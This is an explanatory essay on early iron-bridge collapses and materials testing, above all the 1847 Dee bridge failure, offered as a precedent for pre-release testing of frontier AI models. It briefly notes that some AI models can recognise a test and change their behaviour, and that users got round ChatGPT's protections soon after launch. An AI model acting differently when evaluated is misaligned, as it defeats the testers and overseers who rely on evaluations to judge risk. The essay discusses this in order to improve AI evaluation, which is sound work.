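# Early Bridge Failures, Materials Testing and the Precedent for Evaluating Frontier AI

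## Testing iron, testing AI models and the claim of a precedent

Materials testing means loading samples of a material until they bend or break, so that engineers can tell how much weight a structure made from it will carry. In Britain and the United States, much of the modern practice took shape between the 1840s and the 1910s, when a number of iron railway bridges collapsed under trains. Since about 2023, AI companies and government institutes have tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, before public release. Several writers on AI treat the older practice as a precedent for the newer one, either as a model to copy or as a warning about how long it takes to make a technology safe.

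### Iron under load

A load can pull on a piece of iron, which engineers call tension, or squeeze it, which they call compression. A beam across a gap undergoes both at once. For example, when someone presses on the middle of a plastic ruler that rests on two books, its upper face shortens slightly and its lower face stretches.

Victorian bridge builders used three forms of iron. Cast iron, which founders pour molten into moulds, is very strong in compression but weak in tension, and it snaps with little warning. Wrought iron contains almost no carbon, and workers hammer or roll it into shape while it is hot. It is roughly as strong in tension as in compression, and it stretches before it breaks. Steel has more carbon than wrought iron but less than cast iron. It also stretches before it breaks and is stronger than wrought iron, but it cost too much for most bridges until late in the nineteenth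 century.

The metal had to suit its place in the structure. Penn State's *Dee Bridge Collapse* records that the Tay Bridge in Scotland, which collapsed in 1879, had cast-iron columns and wrought-iron cross-braces. That division makes sense in principle, since columns mostly bear compression and braces mostly bear tension. A cast-iron beam is riskier because its lower face is in tension, which cast iron resists poorly.

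Stress is the force on a bar divided by the area that carries it, which lets engineers compare a thick bar with a thin one. Victorian engineers called it "strain" and gave it in tons per square inch, with a ton being 2,240 pounds. A tensile test pulls a sample apart under a measured load to find its strength and how far it stretches before it breaks. The breaking weight of a beam or bar is the steady load at which it fails. The factor of safety is the breaking weight divided by the greatest load expected in use.

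As a hypothetical example, suppose a bar has a cross-section of 2 square inches and is made of an iron that breaks in tension at 20 tons per square inch. Its breaking weight is 2 × 20 = 40 tons. If the heaviest load it will meet in service is 8 tons, the stress in service is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 tons per square inch, and the factor of safety is 40 ÷ 8 = 5. The spare strength covers what the engineer does not know, such as a flaw inside the metal, a heavier locomotive ten years later, or a mistake in the arithmetic. It does not always prevent fatigue, in which a bar breaks after many thousands of repeated loads, any one of which it could have held.

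The engineer got the figure of 20 tons by destroying a different bar and assuming that this one is like it. Nobody can do that with a finished bridge. An inspector can instead apply a proof load, which is meant to show that the structure holds without breaking it. Suppose the inspector hangs 12 tons on the bar and it holds. The inspector now knows that, for a steady load on that day, the factor of safety is at least 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, but can't tell from the proof load whether the true figure is 1.6 or 5.

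### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used as evidence about risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, applies the term to assessments both before and after release. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), the defining feature of an evaluation is that testers infer a system's properties mainly from examples of its inputs and outputs. An engineer testing an iron bar in 1850 was in a similar position, because the testing machine showed the load at which the bar broke but very little about why.

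Evaluations take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. In red-teaming, people try to provoke the model into doing something it should not. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

The decision is usually whether to release the model, and with what safeguards. One danger is that a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer writes down in advance what level of ability would be worrying and what safeguards it will add if a model reaches that level. Testers then give the model relevant questions and tasks, and may run an uplift study with novices. Based on the results, the developer can release the model as it stands, release it with extra safeguards, or hold it back. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards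 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The companies did this even though nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way.

A result like that is evidence about ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes ability from risk, which capability tests do not measure directly. The same ability poses a different risk in a model offered through a filtered chat service than in one that anyone can download. The result also applies only to the set-up tested, since a model may do much better with tools and a memory than without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that testers record the version of the system, its environment, the task, how they drew out its abilities and the criterion for success. A report on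 an iron bar similarly had to include the bar's dimensions to be useful.

### Who draws the comparison

Some of the best-known AI researchers compare AI with bridges and base serious arguments on the comparison. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed use of it. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, and Stuart Russell. They start from the premise that testing before release can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They note that OpenAI and its testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its protections within a day of its launch. They therefore argue that developers should have to present a safety case that includes numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

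Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. If both figures are right, the rate fell more than sixtyfold. They argue that once developers can state a failure rate, a society can decide how many accidents of a given size it will accept per year and hold developers to that limit.

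In the simplest case, the number could come from testing alone. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. But this holds only if the roads stay as they were during the test, and other drivers may start to behave differently around such cars. For the most capable systems, the paper therefore also asks for a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a checkable proof or probability bound that connects them.

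The paper credits theory with making bridges safe and uses them to argue that tests alone are not enough. This is closer to the opposite of a case for testing AI as the Victorians tested iron, though it is easy to misread it as one. The passage is very short and does not try to separate the effect of theory from that of better steel, outside inspection or materials testing, all of which changed over the same years.

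Others have drawn different lessons from the same bridges. *Learning from other fields*, a slide from a 2002 USENIX computing conference, also gives a one-in-four figure, but for iron truss railway bridges in the 1800s generally. It lists the remedies as learning from failures, redundancy and a safety margin of three to six times the calculated load, followed by the question of what the equivalent margin would be in computing. In *cli's shortform*, an undated post on an AI safety forum, cli guesses at a sequence of trial and error, then rules of thumb, then theory, and only then proper safety engineering. The post presents this as an intuition, and cli asks whether the history supports it.

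For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 signatories of the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Andrew Barto, an early signatory, helped to found reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards. He told them that civil engineers with a new way to build a bridge "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it." Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected to the software motto "move fast and break things" and asked them to imagine hearing it in the railway business.

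Barto's remark is a fair description of engineering now, but it is shaky as history, and the railway business is a poor example. According to Penn State, engineers during the railway boom of the 1840s commonly copied the details of a single successful bridge on other projects. The Dee bridge, built in 1846 for the line from Chester to Holyhead, collapsed under a passing train less than a year later, killing five people. Civil engineers had to learn the caution that Barto and Winfield want AI developers to borrow, and the useful question is how they learned it.

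Barto returned to the comparison in March 2025, when he and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award in computing. He told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice, and he likened it to testing a bridge by having people use it, in the wording of Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports that both winners also thought current fears about AI were overblown, so a person can find the bridge comparison persuasive without expecting a catastrophe.

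Writers on AI also draw on related fields of engineering. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended assessing AI risks with techniques from safety engineering, which has long been applied to aircraft and nuclear reactors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) looks to civil infrastructure, among other fields, and to independent test laboratories whose competence an outside body certifies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares AI benchmarks with the engineering practice of setting a target probability of dangerous failure, and questions how far they meet that standard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons about organisations from past disasters, on the view that much of the danger comes from how a system, including its people, is put together. If that view is right, better tests would probably help only to a limited extent.

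The closest parallel concerns boilers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, compares the American steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 with California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The law of 1838 required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe". The law of 1852 listed permitted boiler materials and required a hydrostatic test, in effect a proof load, in which an inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds. The note also warns against excessive regulation, using the example of the British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament took 31 years to repeal it.

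### Three claims and four intervals

Talk of a precedent tends to run together three separate claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that disasters produced the tests. According to Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), a general lesson of history is that regulation has needed major disasters to prompt it. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, told Struckman and Kupiec that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it." Environmental Law Institute's *The Fall of Cast Iron and the Rise of Industrial Regulation* links the decline of cast iron in British bridge building to the public outcry and investigation that followed the collapses at the Dee in 1847 and the Tay in 1879. If rules come only after a catastrophe, the outlook for AI is poor, because there may be "only one shot",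 as Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, put it. Evidence that engineers were already testing iron before the bridges fell, or that they later did so for commercial reasons, would weaken the claim.

The lag also had no typical length from which someone could say roughly how long AI will take, because it depends on which events are measured. Congress passed the steamboat law of 1852 just 33 days after the loss of the steamboat Henry Clay on the Hudson River, which killed at least 70 people. Measured from the first steamboat law to the first central inspection service, the lag was 33 years. Both figures come from the same law review note, and both are correct. The 33 days may still mislead, because the law's detailed provisions on boilers, lifeboats and the licensing of engineers would have been a lot to draft in a month, which suggests that the work had begun before the wreck.

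The last is that the same kind of test would work for AI. This depends on what made the iron tests informative and whether AI evaluations share it. An iron bar in a testing machine behaves much as an identical bar does in a bridge, whereas some AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Even if disasters did produce the iron tests after a steady and predictable lag, that history would be a poor guide if the same kind of test did not work for AI.

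A lag is meaningful only if we specify its start and end events. Four intervals are enough to compare bridges and AI models on the same scale.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to inquiry | the structure or system fails | an authority appoints people to investigate |
| Inquiry to findings | the authority appoints them | they report their conclusions |
| Findings to common practice | they report | most practitioners do as the findings advise |
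| Failure to binding rule | the structure or system fails | an authority adopts a rule that it can enforce |

The first three intervals run in sequence. The interval from failure to binding rule runs alongside them, and it may end before an inquiry has reported, long after engineers have changed their habits, or never. Common practice is the hardest of these events to date because habits spread from firm to firm without an official start date. Any figure for it is an estimate and can easily be off by several years.

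## Iron testing before the railway disasters, to 1847

The first tensile testing machines were built more than a century before the Dee bridge fell in May 1847, so collapsing railway bridges did not produce the tensile test. Petik (1979), in *The development of material testing machines*, dates Pieter van Musschenbroek's machine for pulling wires apart to 1729.

### The first machines

The largest early iron-testing machines were built to test ships' anchor cables, not bridge parts. C. E. Turner, an engineering professor, found that they appeared when Britain's Navy Board replaced hemp cables with wrought-iron chain. Thomas Brunton, a merchant, had a hydraulic machine in 1813, and Samuel Brown, a naval officer, had a mechanical one in 1814. Such machines were about 100 feet long and could pull with a force of about 100 tons. Within a few years, most of Britain's ports and dockyards had them.

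| Date | Builder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1729 | Musschenbroek | Measuring the strength of wires |
| 1758 | Perronet, France | Pulling, crushing and bending metal |
| 1770 | Gauthey, Paris | Crushing samples of stone for the Panthéon |
| 1813 and 1814 | Brunton and Brown, London | Proving anchor chains |
| 1824 | Lamé, St Petersburg | Pulling structural iron for bridges |
| 1828 | Sayn ironworks, Germany | Pulling metal bars an inch thick |
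| By 1832 | Lagerhjelm, Stockholm, and Woolwich, London | Pulling metal, on machines like Lamé's |

Few of these people were responding to an accident. The Navy Board was buying a new product. The architect of the Panthéon wanted to convince traditionally minded opponents that his design would stand. According to Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, Thomas Telford measured the tensile strength of iron in about 1814 because he had to report on whether a suspension bridge could cross the Mersey at Runcorn. Nobody built that bridge, but Telford used what he had learned for his road bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales, which opened in 1826. The nearest thing to a disaster in Petik's account is the cracked dome of St Peter's in Rome, whose repairers put a chain round it and relied on Musschenbroek's existing strength figures.

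So the claim fails for the tensile test itself. Disasters could still have changed how many engineers used the machines, or who was required to use them.

Most of the machines used a lever. Suppose a beam rests on a pivot, with the iron sample attached 1 inch to one side and a pan for weights hanging 50 inches to the other. The beam balances when the weight times 50 equals the pull times 1, so half a ton in the pan pulls on the iron with 25 tons. Petik records that the Sayn machine had this ratio and reached pulls of 20 to 25 tons. On a round bar an inch across, with an area of about 0.79 square inches, 25 tons is roughly 32 tons per square inch. This was more than enough to break wrought-iron plate, which broke at about 20 tons per square inch.

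The arrangement has drawbacks. The pan has to drop 50 inches for every inch that the sample gives, so the beam soon tips unless someone takes up the slack, as the operator at Sayn did with a hand wheel and a screw. The length of the short arm must also be exact. Gauthey's stone-crusher had a lever 2.3 metres long and a ratio of 1 to 24, so its short arm was less than 10 centimetres. An error of 3 millimetres there would shift every result by about 3%. This is probably why Jean-Baptiste Rondelet, who finished the Panthéon, replaced the bolt at the pivot with a knife-edge. Because Gauthey added his weights one at a time, he knew the strength of a stone only to the nearest weight.

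Designs could still go well beyond the available data. In 1799 and 1800 the House of Commons considered replacing London Bridge with a single cast-iron arch of 600 feet. Its expert witnesses had only experience and theory to guide them. The scientist Thomas Young, whom the committee had not called, used a vice to crush a piece of cast iron an eighth of an inch square. This took only about a ton of force, from which he calculated a strength of about 64 tons per square inch. In 1818 George Rennie published figures from a testing machine, and they agreed fairly well with Young's.

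### Seven years under a steady load

A tensile test takes minutes, but a bridge has to stand for decades. In 1837 the engineer and manufacturer William Fairbairn began to investigate how cast iron holds up under a lasting load. Earlier writers had held that it was unsafe to load cast iron beyond a third of its breaking weight. Fairbairn recalls in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes* (1864) that he wanted to know whether a heavier load would eventually break it. He mentions no accident that prompted the work.

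He laid 1-inch-square cast-iron bars across supports 4 feet 6 inches apart, put a fixed weight on each, and left them there until 1844. Some bars were of cold-blast iron and some of hot-blast iron, which came from furnaces fed with heated air. Each month he measured how far the bars sagged.

| Load | Cold-blast bar, June 1838 and April 1842 | Hot-blast bar, June 1838 and April 1842 |
|---|---|---|
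| 336 lb | 1.316 and 1.308 inches | 1.538 and 1.620 inches |
| 392 lb | 1.824 and 1.828 inches | 1.803 and 1.812 inches |
| 448 lb | 1.457 and 1.449 inches | broke at once |

One of the cold-blast bars under 448 pounds also broke, after 37 days, and Fairbairn could not tell whether the load or an accident had caused the break. Of the others, only the hot-blast bar under 336 pounds sagged noticeably further, by 0.082 inches in nearly four years. He attributed most of the smaller changes to the weather, which was 20 degrees Fahrenheit cooler on the second date.

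These were severe loads. If hot-blast bars broke at 448 pounds or less, a bar carrying 392 had a factor of safety of at most 448 ÷ 392 = 1.14, compared with the 3 required by the old rule. Fairbairn concluded that the rule was wrong and that sound cast iron could bear long, heavy loads better than its reputation suggested. But he also concluded that time matters, because some disturbance always occurs in ordinary conditions and a long strain would eventually weaken the metal. He thought the slightest vibration of the floor might be enough disturbance for the bars carrying 448 pounds.

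Fairbairn's experiment was good but small. The cold-blast bar under 392 pounds sagged more than the one under 448 pounds, so either the printed figure is wrong or supposedly identical bars differed considerably. The larger problem is that he tested the bars under constant weights, while every train loads and unloads a railway girder. Later experiments showed that cast iron withstands repeated loading much less well than a constant load. An engineer who relied only on Fairbairn's favourable results could therefore have built a dangerous bridge.

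### The Versailles accident and Rankine's axles

A broken axle caused the first great railway disaster in France. On 8 May 1842, a train of 18 cars was carrying 600 to 700 people back to Paris from Versailles at unusual speed when an axle of the leading locomotive snapped (Carol 2023, *Mass Death and Funerary Transition*). Both locomotives derailed. Five cars piled up on top of them and caught fire, and locked doors trapped the injured inside. Newspapers gave death tolls from about 40 to more than 150, and the figure settled on at the trial was 55.

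On 7 March 1843, the Institution of Civil Engineers in London heard *On the causes of the unexpected breakage of the Journals of Railway Axles*, a paper by William Rankine, a Scottish engineer in his early twenties. Most engineers who had an opinion on broken axles believed that wrought iron starts out fibrous, slowly "crystallises" in use and becomes brittle. According to the paper's printed summary, Rankine objected that an axle which looks crystalline where it broke may have been crystalline there from the start.

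His better evidence came from five axles, chosen from a large collection that had broken after two to four years of running. Each had failed at the sharp inner corner where the body of the axle meets the journal, the narrower neck that turns in the bearing. A smooth, regular crack ran all the way round the neck to an average depth of about half an inch. It had apparently spread inwards until the sound iron left in the middle was too thin to withstand the next shock. The iron in all five was still fibrous, so crystallisation had not weakened them.

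Rankine blamed the abrupt change of thickness. He proposed forging the journal with a large curve at the shoulder before turning it on the lathe, so that the fibres of the iron ran unbroken round the corner. He had several axles made with one end in the new shape and the other in the usual one, and had both ends struck with a hammer. The usual ends always broke at the first blow, while the curved ends took five to eight blows to break.

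The remedy was sound, although Rankine's explanation was not quite the modern one. He thought the "elastic play" of the fibres stopped suddenly at the shoulder, whereas engineers now say that stress concentrates at a sharp inner corner and starts a fatigue crack there. Open University's *Tay Bridge disaster* considers it almost certain that the Versailles axle failed in this way. Rankine's hammer test was a poor check on his theory, because he had described damage that builds up over years but tested his cure with a handful of heavy blows.

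This is the best case before 1847 for the view that disasters lead to research. *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles* (Smith and Hillmansen, 2004) states that the earliest axle accidents prompted the study of fatigue. The link to Versailles is weaker than the dates suggest. The summary of Rankine's paper does not mention that accident, and a large collection of broken axles implies that breakages were common enough to interest engineers even without it.

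The research settled little. In the discussion, two members turned to the merits of hollow axles. According to Petroski's *Why Things Break* (2007), crystallisation remained the conventional explanation of brittle fractures for the rest of the century, although the French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet had already written of "fatigue" in springs in 1839. Fairbairn still thought crystallisation "not improbable" in 1864. The Open University course suggests that practising engineers did not read the work on fatigue.

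### Model tubes for the Conway and Britannia bridges

The most thorough tests of the period were for two unbuilt bridges, over the River Conway and the Menai Strait. They were to carry the Chester and Holyhead Railway, which also crossed the Dee. Robert Stephenson, the railway's engineer, planned cast-iron arches for both. But an arch is low at its ends, and in April 1845 the Admiralty's advisers insisted on about 100 feet of clear height across the whole width of the ships' channel in the strait.

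A suspension bridge would have given the height, but earlier failures counted against it. A railway suspension bridge at Stockton had heaved so badly under trains that it had to be propped from below, and a road bridge at Montrose had given way under a crowd in 1830 and again in a hurricane in 1838. Stephenson chose a new design, a wrought-iron tube 450 feet long with trains running inside it. *The Britannia and Conway Tubular Bridges* (1850), by the resident engineer, Clark, includes Stephenson's account. Part of his confidence came from a mishap at the launch of the iron steamship Prince of Wales, which left 110 feet of the hull unsupported but did little damage.

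A committee of the House of Commons heard the plan on 5 May 1845 with what Stephenson called "much evident incredulity" and asked for more evidence. Stephenson had already decided to run experiments. The railway's directors approved them, and the company presumably paid, since the line was a private enterprise. Fairbairn ran the tests at his shipyard at Millwall in London. Eaton Hodgkinson, the leading authority on the strength of iron beams, helped him from August.

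Between July and October 1845 they ran 37 tests on about 25 models, nearly all of them tubes of riveted boiler plate. They often repaired a broken tube, cut it in half or turned it over, and tested it again. Most models spanned 11 to 31 feet. The men hung a platform from the middle of each tube, so they needed no lever, which could have introduced errors. They held the platform up with a screw-jack while they loaded it with pigs of iron. Then they lowered the jack, measured how far the tube bent, raised the platform and added more iron, repeating these steps until the tube failed.

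The team tested round tubes first, because they would catch less wind. The thinnest crumpled along the top, and most of the others tore along the rivet holes at the bottom. Oval tubes also lost their shape. Rectangular tubes did better, and the most useful result of the series was that these wrought-iron tubes were stronger with the thicker plate on top. The team had begun with the thickest plates at the bottom, following Hodgkinson's rule for cast-iron beams, which puts most of the metal there because cast iron is weak in tension. One tube, 9.6 inches square and 17 feet 6 inches between supports, had a bottom plate 0.142 inches thick and a top plate 0.075 inches thick. Its top began to give way under 3,788 pounds. Turned upside down, the same tube carried 7,148 pounds before the bottom failed.

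In October they tested a tube with a corrugated top, and its sides tore away from the top at about 10 tons. Stephenson reported to the directors on 9 February 1846 that the tube should be rectangular, with more metal above than below. By Hodgkinson's provisional formula, a full-sized tube of inch-thick plate would carry 747 tons at its centre in addition to its own weight. Stephenson thought this was enough for any real train but left too small a margin, and he asked for more experiments. In March he ordered a larger model with rows of rectangular cells along the top and bottom. The provisional design now had 600 square inches of metal in the top and 400 in the bottom.

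After the tests, the people who had made them still disagreed about whether the tube would need supporting chains once it was up. Fairbairn thought it would not, but Hodgkinson wanted to keep them. Clark later calculated that at Conway the summer heat would lower the middle of a chain by about 9 inches, while 800 tons near the centre of the finished tube bent it by only 3, so at times the chain would have carried nothing. The engineers first planned for a strength of six times the greatest load, and Fairbairn says they raised this to eight because the principle was untried.

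Clark also warns that small models can misrepresent the strength of a full-size structure, a problem that extends well beyond bridges. If a model tube is doubled in size, including the thickness of its plates, the bottom has four times the area and so four times the strength in tension. Clark calculated that the top becomes eight times as strong, because a thin plate's resistance to buckling rises much faster with thickness. The small tubes therefore made the top look weaker than it would be at full size. The sides, by contrast, gave little trouble in the models but needed the greatest care in the real bridges. Clark was Stephenson's assistant and takes his side in a quarrel over who deserved the credit, but the breaking loads he gives for the rectangular tubes match those in Fairbairn's own report.

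Stephenson needed a kind of bridge that nobody had built, Parliament doubted him, and much of the company's money depended on the result, so the testing went ahead without a collapse to force it. The knowledge was also worth money on other projects. Pole records that Fairbairn took out a patent on hollow wrought-iron girders in October 1846, with Stephenson paying half the cost, and that the first bridge to use them, a 60-foot span at Chalk Farm in London, was complete in March 1847.

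### The position in May 1847

Two months later, a British railway engineer could have iron pulled apart in a machine, look up its strength, and proportion a cast-iron beam by Hodgkinson's rules. He also had reason to be careful with cast iron. In *Tubular and Other Iron Girder Bridges* (1850), Dempsey gave 40 feet as the usual limit for a single cast-iron girder under trains, and Fairbairn had warned Stephenson about longer girders strengthened with wrought-iron rods.

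None of the experiments described here tested a beam under a moving load or under thousands of repeated loadings, both of which trains impose on a bridge. No law required engineers to test new designs. A government inspector examined the Dee bridge and approved it on 20 October 1846. After it fell, the railway commissioners disclaimed responsibility for iron bridges their officers had passed, because the officers could make only "a superficial observation" and had no real control over the design.

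Stephenson designed the Dee bridge at about the time that Fairbairn was breaking tubes for him at Millwall. Its girders each had a clear span of 98 feet and were of a type he had helped introduce in about 1839 with a span of 60 feet. He had some experiments made on how the cast iron and the rods worked together, and the results satisfied him. Fairbairn tested the tubes far more severely because they were obviously new.

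## The Dee bridge collapse and the Royal Commission, 1847 to 1849

Stephenson designed what engineers called trussed girders for the Dee, combining cast and wrought iron. Cast iron was cheap and stiff, but its brittleness limited a single casting to about 35 feet, so each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end. Wrought-iron bars along both sides were supposed to take the tension. According to Pole, the bars on each side formed a chain of three long links. The middle link lay level with the bottom of the girder, and the outer two sloped up to bolts about four feet above the girder's top edge. Screws tightened the chain until it pressed upwards on the cast iron.

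Each track ran between a pair of girders. Seen end-on, a girder looked like a capital I, with a narrow horizontal plate, or flange, along the top and a much wider one along the bottom. Velez (2013), in *Design Complacency*, notes that the oak joists under the track rested on the inner edges of the bottom flanges, so a train's weight pressed down on only one side of each girder.

### Stretching a design that had worked

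The first trussed girders were much shorter. Dempsey gives the clear span of the early bridge over the River Lea as 66 feet (Pole gives 60) and the depth of its girders as 36 inches, or 1/22 of the span. The Dee girders were 45 inches deep for a span of 98 feet, or 1/26. A beam gets weaker as it gets longer and stronger as it gets deeper. Hodgkinson's rule for plain cast-iron girders, as given in *Railway*, an article in a handbook for military engineers, is:

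W = 2.166 × a × d ÷ l

Here W is the breaking weight in tons at the middle of the beam, a is the area of the bottom flange in square inches, d is the depth in inches and l is the span in feet. By this rule, each square inch of bottom flange adds 2.166 × 36 ÷ 66 = 1.18 tons of strength at the Lea, but only 2.166 × 45 ÷ 98 = 0.99 tons at the Dee. That is about 16% less, and the longer girder must also carry more weight of its own.

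Petroski sees a common pattern here. Bridges of this type had served well, so engineers used them for longer and longer spans with lower and lower factors of safety. The Dee spans were nearly ten feet longer than any earlier ones, and Velez puts the factor of safety of the castings alone at about 1.5. The bars were meant to raise it to an acceptable level, but Stephenson could not calculate how much they added. His equation for the castings came from tests on much shorter girders.

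Fairbairn had warned Stephenson about long girders of this kind. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* adds that Stephenson faced heavy criticism before the collapse for using cast iron over such a length and for the position of the bars.

The main difficulty was getting the two metals to share the load. A wrought-iron bar pulls hard only once it has stretched, and cast iron cannot bend far enough to stretch it that much. In an extreme case, a glass rod with an elastic band stretched alongside it would snap long before the band carried much load. Dempsey thought no known arrangement could keep the bars at the right length through all changes of temperature. Stephenson himself wrote in 1859 that the girder might break before the truss had done half its duty.

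### The collapse

The girders passed two tests before the bridge opened, and neither revealed the fault. At the foundry, workers placed steady weights evenly on both sides of the flange, and the girders sagged by up to 2.5 inches. Velez reports that these weights were well below the expected daily loads, as Stephenson acknowledged. At the inspection in October 1846, the bridge held when three coupled trains weighing about 90 tons, a proof load heavier than ordinary traffic, crossed it.

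There were also warning signs. One casting cracked before the bridge was finished. Stephenson blamed a manufacturing defect and had the girder propped and the casting replaced. Painters working under the bridge saw the girders sag by 3 to 5 inches as trains passed, and one measured 5½ inches with a ruler. Stephenson and his staff apparently did not know the girders sagged so much.

On 24 May 1847, six trains crossed the Dee bridge safely. Stephenson inspected it that day and was satisfied, but he worried about fire, because cinders from an engine had recently burnt down a bridge on the Great Western Railway. That afternoon, workmen covered the timber deck with five inches of broken stone, which Pole says weighed 18 tons.

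The next train left Chester at about a quarter past six and crossed the first two spans. According to the official account reproduced by the University of Liverpool, the driver was about halfway across the third when he felt the bridge sinking and immediately put on full steam. The engine reached the far side, but a girder broke into three pieces behind it and the carriages fell 36 feet into the river. Five people died, including the stoker, who was thrown from the tender, the wagon that carried the engine's fuel.

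### The inquest

The coroner's inquest, a jury hearing into the cause of the deaths, opened the next day and closed on 17 June. Stephenson argued that the tender had left the rails, probably because a wheel broke, and had struck the girder sideways. He pointed out that traffic had used the bridge without trouble since the autumn, and that in twenty years of building iron bridges he had never had another fail. The well-known engineers Joseph Locke, Charles Vignoles and Thomas Gooch agreed with him.

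The evidence weighed against the claim that a derailment had caused the collapse. Thomas Jones, a milkman watching from another bridge about 700 yards away, testified that he saw a crack open in the girder while the tender was above it. General Charles Pasley, the inspector who had approved the bridge, criticised the arrangement of the bars. Henry Robertson, engineer of the Shrewsbury company whose train had fallen, told the jury that the supposed signs of a derailment could all be disproved.

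Robertson also presented a calculation, and its steps are clear even though the newspaper misprinted some of his figures. He took the breaking weight of one girder as 56 tons at the centre, and a third of that, about 18½ tons, as the safe load. A pair of girders could therefore safely carry 37 tons. A weight spread along a beam strains it about as much as half that weight at the centre, so he counted the 19.3 tons of platform and track as 9.65 tons. He counted the engine and tender as 32 tons.

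| Load on one pair of girders | Equivalent at the centre | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and track | 9.65 tons | 9.65 tons |
| Engine and tender | 32 tons | 41.65 tons |
| New stone ballast, which he put at 25 tons | 12.5 tons | 54.15 tons |

On these figures, the bridge was over its safe load even before the stone was added. The stone reduced the factor of safety from 2.7 (112 ÷ 41.65) to 2.1 (112 ÷ 54.15), without allowing for the girders' own weight or any jolting. Robertson's employer had an interest in blaming the bridge, and Stephenson had one in blaming the train. But the government's two investigators, who had no such stake, also rejected the sideways blow as the cause.

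The investigators were James Walker, a civil engineer, and Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who reached the site two days after the collapse. In their report of 15 June, they judged the bridge strong enough if the cast and wrought iron shared the strain equally, but they found neither sufficient alone and thought it very hard to make them act together. They had also run a locomotive over the surviving spans. According to Petroski, the girders sagged less when the engine was moving than when it stood still, although the moving engine caused noticeable vibrations. Walker and Simmons concluded that cast-iron girders lose strength when heavy loads pass over them repeatedly.

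The jury found that the deaths were accidental and that the girder had been too weak for "quick trains". It considered the eleven remaining girders equally dangerous. It had heard that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction, and declared all of them unsafe to some degree because cast iron was "so brittle and treacherous a metal". The jurors asked the government for an inquiry that would either condemn the design or prove it safe. The coroner ruled that only the finding on the deaths counted as a verdict, but agreed to forward the rest.

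### Why the girder broke

Stephenson later accepted that the design was faulty. He told the Royal Commission that the bars had pulled the ends of the girder towards each other from above, with only the small top flange to resist them. Pole thought the broken pieces confirmed this, because they were shaped like those of a beam whose top had been crushed. Robertson had also noticed metal bulging out at the top of the break.

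In recent decades, most engineers who studied the case have favored twisting as the explanation. Because the track rested on one side of each girder, a passing train would have twisted the girder, and a twisted girder can buckle sideways and then break. Buckling starts in the part under compression, so this explanation also fits damage at the top.

Peter Lewis, a materials engineer at the Open University, argues instead that the girder failed from fatigue. The makers had cast a cavetto moulding where the vertical web met the flange. This concave decorative strip, common in carpentry, had sharp corners, which concentrated stress as the shoulders of Rankine's axles had. On Lewis's account, a small flaw there grew into a crack that lengthened a little with each train, until the girder broke under the ballast and the next train.

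Lewis and his colleague Colin Gagg tested part of this idea. They made a polymer scale model of a section of the girder, bent one of its lower flanges to imitate the one-sided load, and examined it in a polariscope, which uses polarised light to show where a transparent material is under stress. The stress was concentrated at the corners of the moulding. This is good evidence of where a crack would probably start, but it doesn't show that one did, and parts of the broken girder were lost in the river.

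Jones was certain that the crack opened from the bottom, which favours Lewis over the accounts in which the top failed first. But he was 700 yards away, where a girder 45 inches deep looks about a fifth as wide as the full moon, so it would be risky to rely heavily on what he saw. Several causes may well have acted together. A girder with a low factor of safety, loaded off-centre and already cracked, could have carried six trains that day and then broken under the seventh because of the added stone.

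### The question before the Commission

On 24 June, a week after the inquest ended, Edward Strutt, who headed the government's railway commissioners, spoke in the House of Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said engineers had enough experience with cast iron under "steady pressure" but needed more experiments with heavy weights that crossed it at speed and made it vibrate. The foundry test on the Dee girders and Fairbairn's seven-year experiment with loaded bars had both used steady weights.

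A royal warrant appointed the Commission on the Application of Iron to Railway Structures on 27 August 1847, 95 days after the collapse. (Fairbairn later incorrectly gave the year as 1848.) Lord Wrottesley, an astronomer, was the chairman. The other members were Robert Willis, a Cambridge professor; Captain Henry James of the Royal Engineers; the engineers George Rennie and William Cubitt; and Hodgkinson. Captain Douglas Galton was the secretary.

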